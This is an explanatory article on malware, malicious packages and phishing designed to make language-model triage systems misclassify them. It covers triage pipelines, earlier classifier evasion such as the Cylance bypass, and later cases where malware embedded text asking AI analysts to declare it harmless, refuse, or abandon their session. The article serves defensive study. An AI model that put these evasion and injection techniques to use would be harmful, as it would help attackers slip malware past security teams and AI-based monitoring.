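# Malware and phishing designed to be judged benign by AI triage systems

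## How language models sort files, emails and alerts

In computer security, triage is the first sorting of files, emails and alerts by how much attention they need. It is done daily by a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to alerts. An alert is a notice from detection software that something may be wrong, such as a never-before-seen program starting on a laptop or an employee reporting a suspicious email. The great majority of alerts do not point to a threat that needs action. The first tier of analysts closes or escalates each alert, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes. Since 2023, security companies and SOCs have handed part of this sorting to large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Some attackers have responded by writing parts of their malware and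 phishing emails for the model, hoping it will label them harmless.

SOCs turned to these models because their analysts cannot read everything. A mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes, according to SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). Ten minutes is probably too few. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike put the time to review one detection at about an hour. The average was 75 minutes in a survey of 250 professionals by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*). The respondents' organizations left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents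 said that an uninvestigated alert later became a material security incident. Another vendor's survey, covered by Techzine, puts the unaddressed share at 63%, so these percentages are rough at best.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how long a model takes per alert and found a range of 0.9 to 6 seconds. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, a wider category than LLMs, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

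The systems in use differ in detail but follow the same basic steps. Software called an evidence collector extracts facts and text from the file, email or alert. The system combines this evidence with its maker's instructions in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. A rule or a person then acts on the verdict by closing the item, leaving it in a queue, escalating it to a more senior analyst or blocking it.

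The usual verdicts are benign, unknown, suspicious and malicious, but makers use different scales. Knostic, a company that supplies AI verdicts on code-editor extensions to the file-scanning service VirusTotal, uses benign, suspicious and malicious and adds a risk level, according to VirusTotal (2026). In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grade alerts from low to critical.

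### A suspicious file

VirusTotal, which Google owns, scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Its Code Insight feature also passes files to Google's Gemini models. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how this works for new Mac programs. A program's full code, translated into readable form, would often be too long for the model and too slow to produce. An evidence collector therefore picks out the points where the program starts running, the main system functions it calls (its imports), the readable text inside it (its strings) and summaries of selected functions. Gemini receives all of this in a single call and returns a short report.

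Almost everything in that prompt comes from whoever wrote the program. An attacker can put any text in the strings without changing what the program does. The attacker also chooses the imports, but with less freedom, because a program that opens a network connection has to call something that opens one. The defender's own tools produce the function summaries, but these describe the attacker's code. In this test, VirusTotal deliberately gave the model nothing else, neither metadata nor earlier antivirus results. Code Insight's opinion is therefore independent of those results, but the model also has no outside information to check the file's contents against.

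Code Insight was useful as a second opinion. On October 18, 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple programs it had never seen before. Antivirus engines flagged 67 of them, and Code Insight flagged 164. Manual analysis confirmed that several of those 164 were malware that no engine had caught. Code Insight also helped identify 30 files that Microsoft's engine had wrongly flagged. But it made mistakes too. It accurately described a component of a legitimate programming tool, then labeled it malicious because the prompt included no information about the component's purpose.

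Other pipelines add evidence that the defender produces. A signature check shows whether a known publisher signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) explains how these records now show which process started which and which files each one wrote. An attacker can alter that chain only by changing how the program works, which is harder than changing its strings. But a sandbox record still includes some text the attacker chose, such as file names and command lines. For example, one sample in the same post ran an unmodified Windows component under a random name.

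Code Insight supplies a verdict and an explanation, and the verdict's effect depends on who uses it. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people extend with add-on packages called skills, has connected Code Insight to its marketplace. According to OpenClaw, a benign verdict approves a skill automatically, a suspicious one leaves it available with a warning, and a malicious one blocks the download. The marketplace rescans every active skill daily. VirusTotal (2026) states that the goal is to summarize what a skill does rather than what it claims to do, but the model has to do this by reading a package whose claims and code come from the same author. When VirusTotal (2023) launched Code Insight, it expected attackers to develop new ways around it and wanted an analyst to oversee its output, but with automatic approval, no analyst normally reviews a skill that Code Insight judges benign.

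### A reported email

Email triage usually begins when an employee reports a message. According to Microsoft figures cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), 90% of the emails reported as phishing are false alarms, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that one is harmless.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses what the company's documentation calls "large language model (LLM)–based analysis". A report of a suspicious message creates an alert, which starts the agent automatically. According to Microsoft, the agent evaluates the meaning of the message, inspects its links and files, and looks for signs of intent. It closes the alert if it judges it a false positive, and otherwise leaves the incident open for an analyst to investigate. It records an explanation in both cases. An analyst can overturn the classification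 and, for email, teach the agent to treat similar messages differently.

Under this division of labor, which Microsoft describes in its documentation, a person follows up every message that the agent classifies as malicious. Nobody has to review the messages it classifies as harmless, although the log is available to check. The agent can therefore act alone on messages it classifies as harmless, which is the classification a phisher wants.

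The email version has been in general release since November 2025 (Pinkston, 2025, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*). Microsoft has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts. Pinkston also describes a separate system for messages that customers send to Microsoft for a second look. It combines LLMs with older machine-learning models and human review. Previously, human graders did most of the work and customers often waited several hours.

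In an email pipeline, the attacker writes the subject, the body, the sender's display name, any attachment and the source code of any linked web page. The defender can check whether the message came from the domain it claims, look up that domain's reputation and open the link in a sandbox. An employee's report of the email adds a little evidence that neither the attacker nor the defender produced.

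### An alert about activity on a network

Many alerts are not about a single file or message. Khanna and colleagues worked with detections from Windows computers. Each detection includes the command lines, names and paths of the process that triggered it and of that process's parent and grandparent, how common the file is locally and worldwide, the severity the sensor assigned, and sometimes analysts' notes on related cases. Canale's simulated SOC sends the model an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background from the organization's records of people and devices. The model returns a verdict, a confidence score and the events it relied on. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

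An intruder writes less of this material than the author of a file does, but some of it all the same.

| Item | What the attacker wrote or chose | What the defender produced |
|---|---|---|
| File | Strings, embedded metadata, names, imports | Signature check, sandbox record, antivirus results |
| Email | Subject, body, attachments, source of linked pages | Sender authentication, domain reputation, sandbox record of the link |
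| Alert | Command lines, file names and paths | Severity, how common the file is, device and identity records |

These fields may all look alike by the time they reach the model. Unlike a plain prompt, some designs track where each field came from, who could have written it and whether anyone has verified it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text in the material under analysis that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the strings from a file and the body of an email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The system can put markers around the evidence and state that everything between them is data, but the markers and the statement are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions and disregard those that appear elsewhere,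 but does not guarantee it.

Database software once had a similar problem, when text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Current language models have no equally firm separation, which is a particular problem for triage. A script consists of commands and a phishing email consists largely of requests, so a triage model has to closely examine text that reads like instructions without obeying it.

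Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) examined an early malware sample with an embedded prompt injection, which failed against both OpenAI models the team tried. The researchers were more worried about trusting the final verdict to a model that processes hostile input than about this sample.

Text in an item can also manipulate a model without giving it instructions, by offering a false but plausible explanation of why the item's suspicious features are innocent. Warning the model about instructions is of limited use against these false explanations. Canale's prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but false explanations in fields that an attacker could write still led it to dismiss more real attacks.

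### What the attacker controls and sees

A typical attacker controls the file or email, or some fields of an alert, and can revise that content for as long as they like before anyone examines it. They do not see the prompt and cannot directly edit the defender's records. They also may not know which model is used or what other evidence it receives.

Attackers differ in how much they can learn about the verdict. Microsoft's agent writes its verdict into an incident record in the customer's security portal, which the sender of a phishing email can't access. OpenClaw's marketplace displays the scan result on every skill's page, with a link to the full VirusTotal report. Users need that information to decide what to install, and honest publishers need it to contest mistakes, but malicious publishers can read it too. An experiment that lets the attacker see verdicts is therefore a fair model of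 a public marketplace, but it gives the attacker more information than someone sending phishing emails to a company would have.

### Errors, downgrades and delay

A triage system can label a harmless item a threat (a false positive), which wastes an analyst's time, or label a malicious item harmless (a false negative), which may do much more damage. Any system that closes items by itself has to accept some false negatives. The analysts who advised Khanna and colleagues were comfortable with automatic closing at 98% precision, where 2 in every 100 items the system closes are malicious. At the setting meant to achieve this, the CrowdStrike system could close 64.8% of the benign detections. But its precision fell from 98.0% on the data used to choose the setting to 90.8% on the final test data, so roughly one in every eleven items it closed was malicious. The detections were ordinary ones from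 a large SOC.

Other measurements vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark for security incident analysis, GPT-5 recognized nearly all the false alarms in two small sets totaling 135 alerts and caught most real attacks; weaker models did clearly worse. Canale's model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale had filled the simulation with harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers responding to an emergency, which made the test harder and arguably more realistic. None of these tests included text written to influence the model, and any errors caused by such manipulation would be additional.

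An attacker can also gain from a downgrade, a change to a less severe verdict that may stop short of benign. OpenClaw's marketplace blocks a skill judged malicious but lets anybody install a suspicious one after a warning. OPSWAT's *Report Verdict* documents a file scanner whose "malicious" and "likely malicious" verdicts both mean that the defender should block the file, while the next verdict down calls only for a further check. In a SOC, a less severe verdict can move an item down the queue, where analysts may never reach it.

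Even if somebody eventually opens a malicious item, the delay gives the attacker time. In December 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Antivirus engines do not always catch malware in the meantime. One of the Mac programs in VirusTotal's October 2025 test downloaded further malicious code and sent the victim's data to its operator. Code Insight identified it on the first day, when no antivirus engine did, and it took nine days for three engines to flag it.

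## Evasion of earlier malware and spam classifiers

Spammers were writing email to evade software filters long before anyone used language models for triage. Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns from labeled examples how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. These filters worked well until spammers began adding ordinary words to their messages and breaking up words typical of spam with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers devised new ones.

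Retraining a filter on recent mail helps when spam changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new product to sell, but spammers were changing their messages to evade the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started from this observation and treated filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer.

### Classification as a game

In this game, an email is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for example whether each word in a vocabulary is present. The classifier labels x as spam or innocent. The adversary can turn a spam message x into a modified message x′, at a cost W(x, x′) that adds up the costs of the individual changes. Getting a message past the filter is worth a fixed amount, ΔU. The adversary finds the cheapest x′ that the filter would pass, and sends it only if

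W(x, x′) < ΔU.

Otherwise, the attacker sends the original unchanged. The drawback of changing a message need not be financial, since an advertisement that a spammer rewrites too heavily no longer sells anything.

A naive Bayes filter gives each message a score:

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)].

Each word in a message raises or lowers its spam score by a fixed amount, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam lowers the score regardless of the rest of the message, so adding enough of these words, even irrelevant ones, can get an obvious advertisement past the filter.

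Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter anticipates this. It replaces the probability that a spammer would write x′ with the probability that a spammer would end up sending it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the adversary would send as x′.

A message now looks suspicious if it barely passes the filter and is only a few easy changes away from typical spam. The probability that innocent mail would look like this stays the same, because honest senders are not trying to beat the filter.

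The researchers tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

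These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter knows how the adversary will respond. In practice, both sides have to guess. The contest also didn't settle down when the researchers ran it for many rounds. The innocent words that the adversary added came to look like signs of spam, so the adversary dropped them, and then they looked innocent again. Dritsoula et al. (2017) still considered it an open problem to find the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims.

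### How a file becomes a score

A malware classifier also has to turn its input into numbers, and one way is to have experts choose the features. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows malware detectors, describes a standard set of 2,381 features covering a program's imports, the properties of its header and sections, and how random its bytes look. An algorithm then learns from labeled files how much weight to give each feature.

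This approach is still in use and performs well on ordinary malware. *EMBER2024* (2025), a large public benchmark, collected data on more than 3.2 million files and trained classifiers on them. One of these classifiers catches 94.48% of malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). It does much worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had initially missed.

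The other way is to feed the file's raw bytes to a neural network. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced one called MalConv, which can take in about two million bytes. MalConv first replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. It then scans the file in blocks of 500 bytes with 128 filters, each of which responds to a different kind of pattern. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the file, and its final layers turn these values into a probability that the file is malware.

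Keeping the strongest response from anywhere in the file makes sense for Windows programs, whose parts can appear in almost any order, but it also lets a pattern count even if the program never uses the bytes that contain it. In training, the network gets a single label for each file, with no indication of which of the two million bytes justify it, so it learns whatever happens to separate the malicious examples from the harmless ones. Raff and colleagues avoided the common practice of taking harmless files from a clean Windows installation, because models trained that way learned to recognize "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

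An attacker can exploit this, since a file can contain material typical of harmless software and still be malware. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) tested how far such material could move MalConv's score by adding bytes to 200 malicious files. The bytes had no effect on what the programs did, and the researchers chose them with full access to the network. The added bytes got 60% of the files past MalConv while making up less than 1% of its input. Random bytes had little effect, so the extra length alone does not explain the result. The researchers trained their own copy of MalConv, with far fewer files than the original and half the input length, and acknowledged that both differences may have made evasion easier.

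Research on byte-level detection has since moved from networks like MalConv toward transformers, the architecture behind language models, as *Bytes to Threats* (2026) recounts.

### The Cylance case

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a popular video game to a malicious file was often enough to make Cylance's antivirus software treat the file as harmless. Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign, and Skylight's researchers found that the model was biased in favor of the game. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps because the product kept flagging them by mistake.

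Skylight reported that its bypass of Cylance's AI antimalware worked on all of the top ten malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The project took about a week, including the blog post. Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass" and reported a 50% success rate in its own tests. CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), cites both Cylance's figure and a reported rate of about 85%. It concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate and would not have to be able to rewrite the malware.

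Skylight published the bypass without warning Cylance first, because its researchers did not consider it a software vulnerability. Cylance deployed a fix three days later. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and it advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

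If SC Media's account is right, the weakness began as an attempt to reduce false positives. That is awkward for triage, because false positives are the main reason for automating it. Attackers can benefit from imitating anything a system learns to treat as a sign of safety, unless it is hard to fake.

### A changed file must still work

Much of the early research on fooling classifiers used images, where an attacker can change any pixel and still have an image. Malware is harder to alter because a single wrong byte can stop a program from running.

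*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes the problem space, which contains actual files, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier receives. A function φ turns a file z into its features, x = φ(z). An attacker can often easily calculate a change δ such that the classifier would label x + δ benign. But φ has no inverse that would turn x + δ back into a file, and there may be no working program with those features.

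An attacker therefore has to change the file itself, subject to four constraints:

- The attacker can make only some kinds of change, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The program must still do what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as removing code that never runs.

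Meeting these constraints has side effects. For example, a new function call needs valid inputs and may bring in other code, both of which change more features. The classifier therefore receives x + δ + η, where x is the original feature vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side effects. An attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score. For images, η is zero because each pixel can change independently.

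A success rate measured only on lists of numbers is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work with real malware. If no change to the numbers can fool the classifier, no change to the file can either, but a change to the numbers that does fool it may not be possible in a real file.

Even so, the constraints did not protect the Android malware detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues tested. Using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they added working parts of harmless apps to malicious ones and produced an evasive version of every detected sample that their tools could process, most in less than 100 seconds. They had to change more features to evade a hardened version of the detector, but every attack still succeeded. However, they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which examined apps only through static analysis, without running them.

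One defense is a classifier in which adding features to a file can only make it look more malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier test of this idea on Windows malware, in which the detection rate fell by an average of 13% and false positives were high.

The four constraints are much less restrictive for text, such as the strings in a program. A phishing email has no code to break, although it still has to persuade its human reader. A triage model that gives weight to such text is therefore vulnerable to changes that take an attacker very little effort.

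### Adversarial training and its price

The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which developers manipulate malicious files, label them correctly and add them to the training data. It can work very well against the manipulation the developers anticipated. Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained byte-level detectors this way in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). At best, they cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, according to their project report, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (CPS-VO, 2023). Training on some attacks also helped against others.

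Training a detector against one kind of attack does not always protect it against another. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an attack that altered the classifier's numerical input directly still succeeded every time against detectors trained on changes to working files. Training against the numerical attack did not reliably protect against changes to working files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) similarly reports that a detector trained on numerical changes correctly classified 99.1% of unmodified files but still let through about 72% of manipulated ones.

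Adversarial training often makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the earliest of these experiments, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), overall accuracy stayed about the same but false positives increased. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), a phishing classifier's accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%.

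Training a classifier to withstand larger changes to its input can sharply reduce its accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concerns Magika, a Google model that identifies file types as part of a larger malware detection system. Magika's architecture reached 99% accuracy with ordinary training. Training it to withstand changes to 10 bytes reduced this to 97%, and training for 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. At a large email provider, even the drop to 97% would affect a great many people.

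Adversarial training can lower a classifier's performance at first but may improve it over time. In *REPLICANT* (2026), two forms of adversarial training lowered the initial F1 score, a single measure that reflects both missed malware and false alarms, by an average of 3.1 and 5.6 points. But each improved performance over the whole test period for four of the seven classifiers, apparently because training on manipulated samples prepared them for unfamiliar malware.

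### Obfuscated code and language models

Words from a video game changed Cylance's score because of a statistical association. A language model can pick up such associations too, but it also responds to what words mean, so an attacker can give it an instruction or a false explanation.

An AI model can explain code it has never seen, which might make it harder to fool by changing the code's appearance. Two studies from 2025 tested this using obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. In both, models had to find vulnerabilities, the mistakes that leave legitimate software open to attack, rather than recognize malware, so the results are indirect evidence about triage.

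Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, gave three models 40 short C functions, half of them vulnerable and half secure. They then obfuscated the functions with a compiler. They asked each model every question three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 20) | Secure functions cleared (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80% → 52.5% | 17 → 16 | 15 → 5 |
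| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 67.5% → 57.5% | 15 → 16 | 12 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% → 60% | 14 → 18 | 12 → 6 |

In Böke and Torka's tests, obfuscation made the models less accurate because they flagged most of the secure functions as vulnerable. The models still flagged about as many vulnerable functions as before, or more, although Böke and Torka write that obfuscation led them to mistake vulnerable functions for benign ones. In a triage system, this would create extra work for analysts rather than get the attacker a benign verdict. The sample is small, and the published comparison does not separate the effect of obfuscation from that of using a compiler's intermediate code, which may be harder for the models to analyze than C even without obfuscation.

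*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test. GPT-4o used 19 techniques to obfuscate 565 vulnerable files in four programming languages, and 15 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama then examined the obfuscated files. A model succeeded only if it named the right type of vulnerability.

Obfuscation made little difference overall. Depending on the language, in 7.5% to 10.7% of tests models missed a vulnerability they had found in the original file, and in 6.4% to 8.1% they found one they had previously missed. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading cues, such as a reassuring name or comment.

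One technique, virtualization, did serious damage that is not visible in the averages. It replaces a program's code with instructions for a custom interpreter, so a reader has to understand the interpreter before the program. Virtualization cut DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 24% to 5% on C++ files, but only from 78% to 74% on Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Some of the C++ drop might reflect errors GPT-4o made in rewriting the code, since a model would be marked wrong for missing a vulnerability that the rewrite had accidentally removed.

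Li and colleagues also counted how often the models reported any vulnerability, correct or not. Obfuscation rarely lowered this rate and often seemed to raise it. Changing only the names in C files raised one Qwen model's rate from 39% to 80%. But every file in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Given what happened to the secure functions in Böke and Torka's experiment, at least part of this improvement may be indiscriminate flagging.

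It is unclear whether stronger models resist obfuscation better. Li and colleagues report in one place that models with more than 8 billion parameters were more robust, and in another that larger models were often less stable. They also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex, on a small selection of files. The agents found more vulnerabilities than most of the plain models, with or without obfuscation, but they still had trouble with virtualization. Newer models have since replaced every model tested in either study.

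Obfuscation can also make malware more likely to be flagged, a risk that predates language models. Pierazzi and colleagues noted that antivirus companies often classify a file as malicious simply because it is obfuscated. The language models in Böke and Torka's experiment similarly treated code they could not easily read as more suspicious. Obfuscation may keep a model from describing a program correctly without leading it to judge the program safe.

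## Malware and software packages that carry text for AI analysts

Since early 2025, researchers have found malware containing text written for any AI system that might examine the file. Unlike obfuscation, which makes code harder for a model to understand, this text is easy for a model to read. It does nothing when the malware runs. The attackers hope it will change the system's conclusion or stop the system from reaching one.

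| Date | Item | Linked to | What the author wanted from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | FRUITSHELL, a script for controlling a Windows computer remotely | Public tool, text later copied by others | A harmless verdict |
| June 2025 | Skynet, an unfinished Windows program | Unknown | A harmless verdict |
| December 2025 | A fake add-on for a JavaScript tool | Unknown | A harmless verdict |
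| June 2026 | Hades, a wave of infected Python packages | The actor behind the earlier Miasma attacks | A harmless verdict or a refusal |
| June 2026 | macOS.Gaslight, a Mac backdoor | North Korea-aligned activity | Doubt about its own session |
| August 2026 | GuardBreaker, a technique in a Windows script | UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group | A refusal |
| By September 2026 | A JavaScript package padded with repeated text | Unknown | Exhausted reading capacity |

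The differences in the last column matter for triage because a benign verdict, a refusal and an unfinished analysis can each lead to a different action.

### Declaring the item harmless

The most direct approach is to assure the model that the file is safe. The earliest example collected by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, is FRUITSHELL. It is a reverse shell, a script that connects a victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that the malware's author left a note for AI models, describing the script as a harmless arithmetic exercise that needs no analysis. The note combines a prompt injection with a false explanation, since the script does no such arithmetic. The deception is not subtle, because any model that reads the code can find the mismatch.

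FRUITSHELL may not have started out as a criminal tool. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems. Assured (2025), summarizing Google's findings, lists it as publicly available. But according to Fetterman, Google's researchers also reported that it was active in the wild.

An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research found that the program looked for signs of a sandbox, tried to read a private login key, and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. It seemed half finished, since it printed the stolen data on the victim's machine instead of sending it to anyone. Its author had also included text asking any AI model analyzing it to ignore its earlier instructions, take on a different task, and report that it had found no malware.

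This sample failed against both models Check Point Research tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The o3 model continued its analysis, and GPT-4.1 gave a similar result. The researchers thought the request was poorly written and could only speculate about the motive, which might have been practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. The test covered only one clumsy request and two models that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how a better-written request would do.

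In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension of a popular code-checking tool. Koi Security had found a sentence in version 1.2.1 that described the code as legitimate and tested. The package never ran, logged or otherwise used the sentence. It had the opposite of its intended effect, because Koi Security's scanner flagged the package for containing it.

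The package had been on npm since February 2024 and had 18,988 downloads, and it was still available when The Hacker News published its report. Its long availability is not evidence that the text worked, because AI systems may never have examined the package before, and the download count does not indicate whether anyone scanned it first. The upload date also does not prove that the text is older than FRUITSHELL, because the author could have added it in a later version.

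Hades was a much larger operation, part of a series of attacks known as Shai-Hulud and Miasma, in which the attackers take over developers' accounts and publish infected versions of their software. The malware steals passwords and access tokens, then uses them to infect more packages. On June 8, 2026, it turned up in ensmallen, a popular machine-learning package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. StepSecurity (2026) found text in the malware instructing any model that read it to ignore the malicious code, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a report saying so. StepSecurity warned that scanners that pass raw text to a model could miss the malware as a result, but it did not describe one that had.

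Hades also plants instructions in the configuration files of AI coding tools, including Claude, Codex and Gemini. The attackers use these instructions to get a developer's own assistant to start the malware, which is a separate problem from influencing an AI analyst's verdict.

### Making the model refuse or stop

AI companies train their models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Some attackers now put such a request in their malware, hoping that the model will refuse to continue the analysis. A refusal is not a benign verdict, so whether it helps the attacker depends on how the triage system handles files that its model will not analyze.

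The attackers behind Hades also tried this. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions combined with material that would violate a model's safety policies. Socket, a company that scans software packages, thought this could make the model in a weak pipeline refuse, become confused or classify the file too early. StepSecurity emphasizes the request for a clean report, while Socket emphasizes refusal, and the attackers may have been satisfied with either result.

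Socket also stressed that the text was "not a magical bypass", because pattern-matching rules, deobfuscation tools and behavioral rules all still worked. It considered the trick practical only against naive systems that rely on a language model first.

According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), attackers published six of the infected packages in under a minute, and the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Endor Labs considers it an immediate red flag that the attackers uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool, and text inside a package cannot change the record of how it was uploaded.

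By then, Socket had counted 471 infected package versions across the wider campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. Many of them probably carried no text for AI models. Zscaler, another security company, compared Hades with two other stages of the campaign and found attempts to evade AI scanners only in Hades. The idea had some precedent in this family of malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analyzing it.

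In August 2026 the security company ESET reported the same tactic in an attack on a target in Ukraine. It attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that typically targets the transportation and energy sectors. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group has previously broken into organizations and handed validated targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, had documented the infection chain in July.

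The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program used only by UAC-0099 to download further malware. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the group added a request for weapons instructions so that an AI scanner would stop inspecting the script before reaching the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. In other recent attacks, the group had checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools, so trying to stop an AI scanner fits its habits.

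ESET infers that UAC-0099 was planning for the possibility that the target's defenses included an AI system. The group may have known of one, or may have been guessing, since adding the text took almost no effort. The accounts of GuardBreaker show what the group intended, but they do not identify a scanner that stopped because of the text.

### Making the model doubt its session

The Mac malware macOS.Gaslight carries text that makes no request of the AI model analyzing it. SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, began examining the program after Apple updated the Mac's built-in malware protection to recognize it in early June 2026. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal on May 22. The program lets its operator run commands on a victim's Mac and can collect browser data, command histories and a copy of the database that holds the user's saved passwords.

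It also contains 38 fake system messages about technical failures such as an expired session or a full disk. SentinelLABS concluded that the author wanted an AI agent to mistake these for messages from its own software, treat its session as failing, and abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Earlier malware of this kind used a single block of text.

Gaslight's messages work more like false explanations than instructions. They describe the model's working conditions, so a warning not to obey commands in a file may not cover them. They would probably have the most effect on an agent that analyzes a file in many steps and can decide to stop. When a system makes only a single call to a model, as VirusTotal's Code Insight does for Mac programs, the model has less of a session to abandon.

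SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity, partly because Apple's detection rule for it belongs to a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean malware. SentinelLABS analyzed the program without running it and did not report testing the messages on a model.

When SentinelLABS published its analysis, none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file. This is concerning, but it does not show that the fabricated messages work. Conventional engines look for known patterns and suspicious properties, and would not interpret a message about a full disk as a fault in their own operation. Apple's rule identifies the program by its hash, a digital fingerprint of one exact file, so it would not catch a modified copy.

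### Exhausting the model's reading capacity

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. ESET describes an npm package whose author padded its main file with an enormous amount of repeated text, apparently to fill the window before the model reached the malicious script. Socket found that the package also contained prompt injection, material meant to trigger safety refusals, and obfuscated code. Someone who combines so many methods may be testing what AI scanners will miss. If a scanner did miss the package, the combination would make it hard to tell which method was responsible.

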